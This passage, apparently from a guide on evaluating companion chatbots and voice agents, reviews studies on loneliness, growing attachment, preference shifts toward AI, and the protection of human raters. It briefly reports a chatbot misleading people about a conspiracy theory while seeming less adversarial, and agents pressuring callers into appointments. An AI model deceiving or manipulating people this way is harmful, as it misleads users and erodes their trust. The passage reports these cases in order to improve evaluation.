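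The instructions for the engaging voice changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so the trial can't separate the effects of delivery and content. Every group also used a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness could be due to the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design that avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to three weeks of either the companion chatbot Replika or an activity without AI.

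The later studies mostly concern chatbots in general. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how an early rating can mislead. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. Some got versions that behaved like a friend, and others got colder ones. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the friendly versions, which brought no detectable benefit to emotional or social health. A developer who tested the friendly versions only once would have measured their appeal at its highest and missed the growing attachment.

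Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal problems with an agreeable chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than those who had a neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people.

Using a chatbot can also change the preferences evaluators are trying to measure. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 981-person trial and found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. In separate experiments, people spent five minutes sharing an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who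 had talked to a person.

The longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavy social use reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. This study is also the hardest to interpret, because the associations were small, the study didn't assign people to use the service, and the 63% who didn't return may have fared differently.

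Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' wellbeing. A developer therefore can't assume that long-term use of a voice agent is harmful or harmless. To find out, the developer needs a trial that compares people who use the agent with people who don't, measuring both groups before use begins and again weeks later.

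### What only listeners can say

For some safety questions, the listener's opinion is the best evidence. If a caller says that an agent offended them or made them uncomfortable, an outside expert cannot overrule them. Listeners' opinions are also the best evidence of whether people find it acceptable for an agent to sound human or ask about their mood, although different groups may give different answers.

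Callers' reports of pressure can reveal a problem, but a lack of them doesn't show that an agent is safe. A caller who felt pushed into accepting an appointment is the authority on that feeling, and the developer should take the complaint seriously. But a caller who felt no pressure may still have been manipulated. In the conspiracy study, people found the chatbot less adversarial when it was misleading them.

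Low ratings are useful even when the agent is accurate, because some callers who find a correct warning disrespectful may hang up before it ends. The developer can try gentler wording, then check that the agent still gives the warning when callers argue.

### Protecting the raters

Evaluators who want opinions on harmful replies have to play those replies to people. In Ivry and Watanabe's small check alone, people listened to unsafe dialogues 500 times. A threat spoken in a lifelike voice may upset listeners more than the same words on a page, and may upset those who have lived through something similar even more.

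Evaluators should describe the material before raters agree to take part, keep sessions short and offer support afterwards. Raters should be able to skip a recording or leave without losing pay. When a question concerns only the words, a transcript may spare raters from hearing the voice. People from a group that an agent insults should not have to listen to hundreds of examples.

Evaluators should record how many raters stop listening to a reply and report that number with the ratings, because the missing ratings affect the results. Suppose 16 raters give a reply an average of 2 out of 5 for harm, and four others find it too distressing to finish. If those four would have rated it 5, the average across all 20 would be 2.6, but the analyst sees 2.0.

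Correcting false advice before raters leave can work well. After misleading participants, Costello and colleagues gave them a second conversation that corrected the false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale, to slightly below where it had started.
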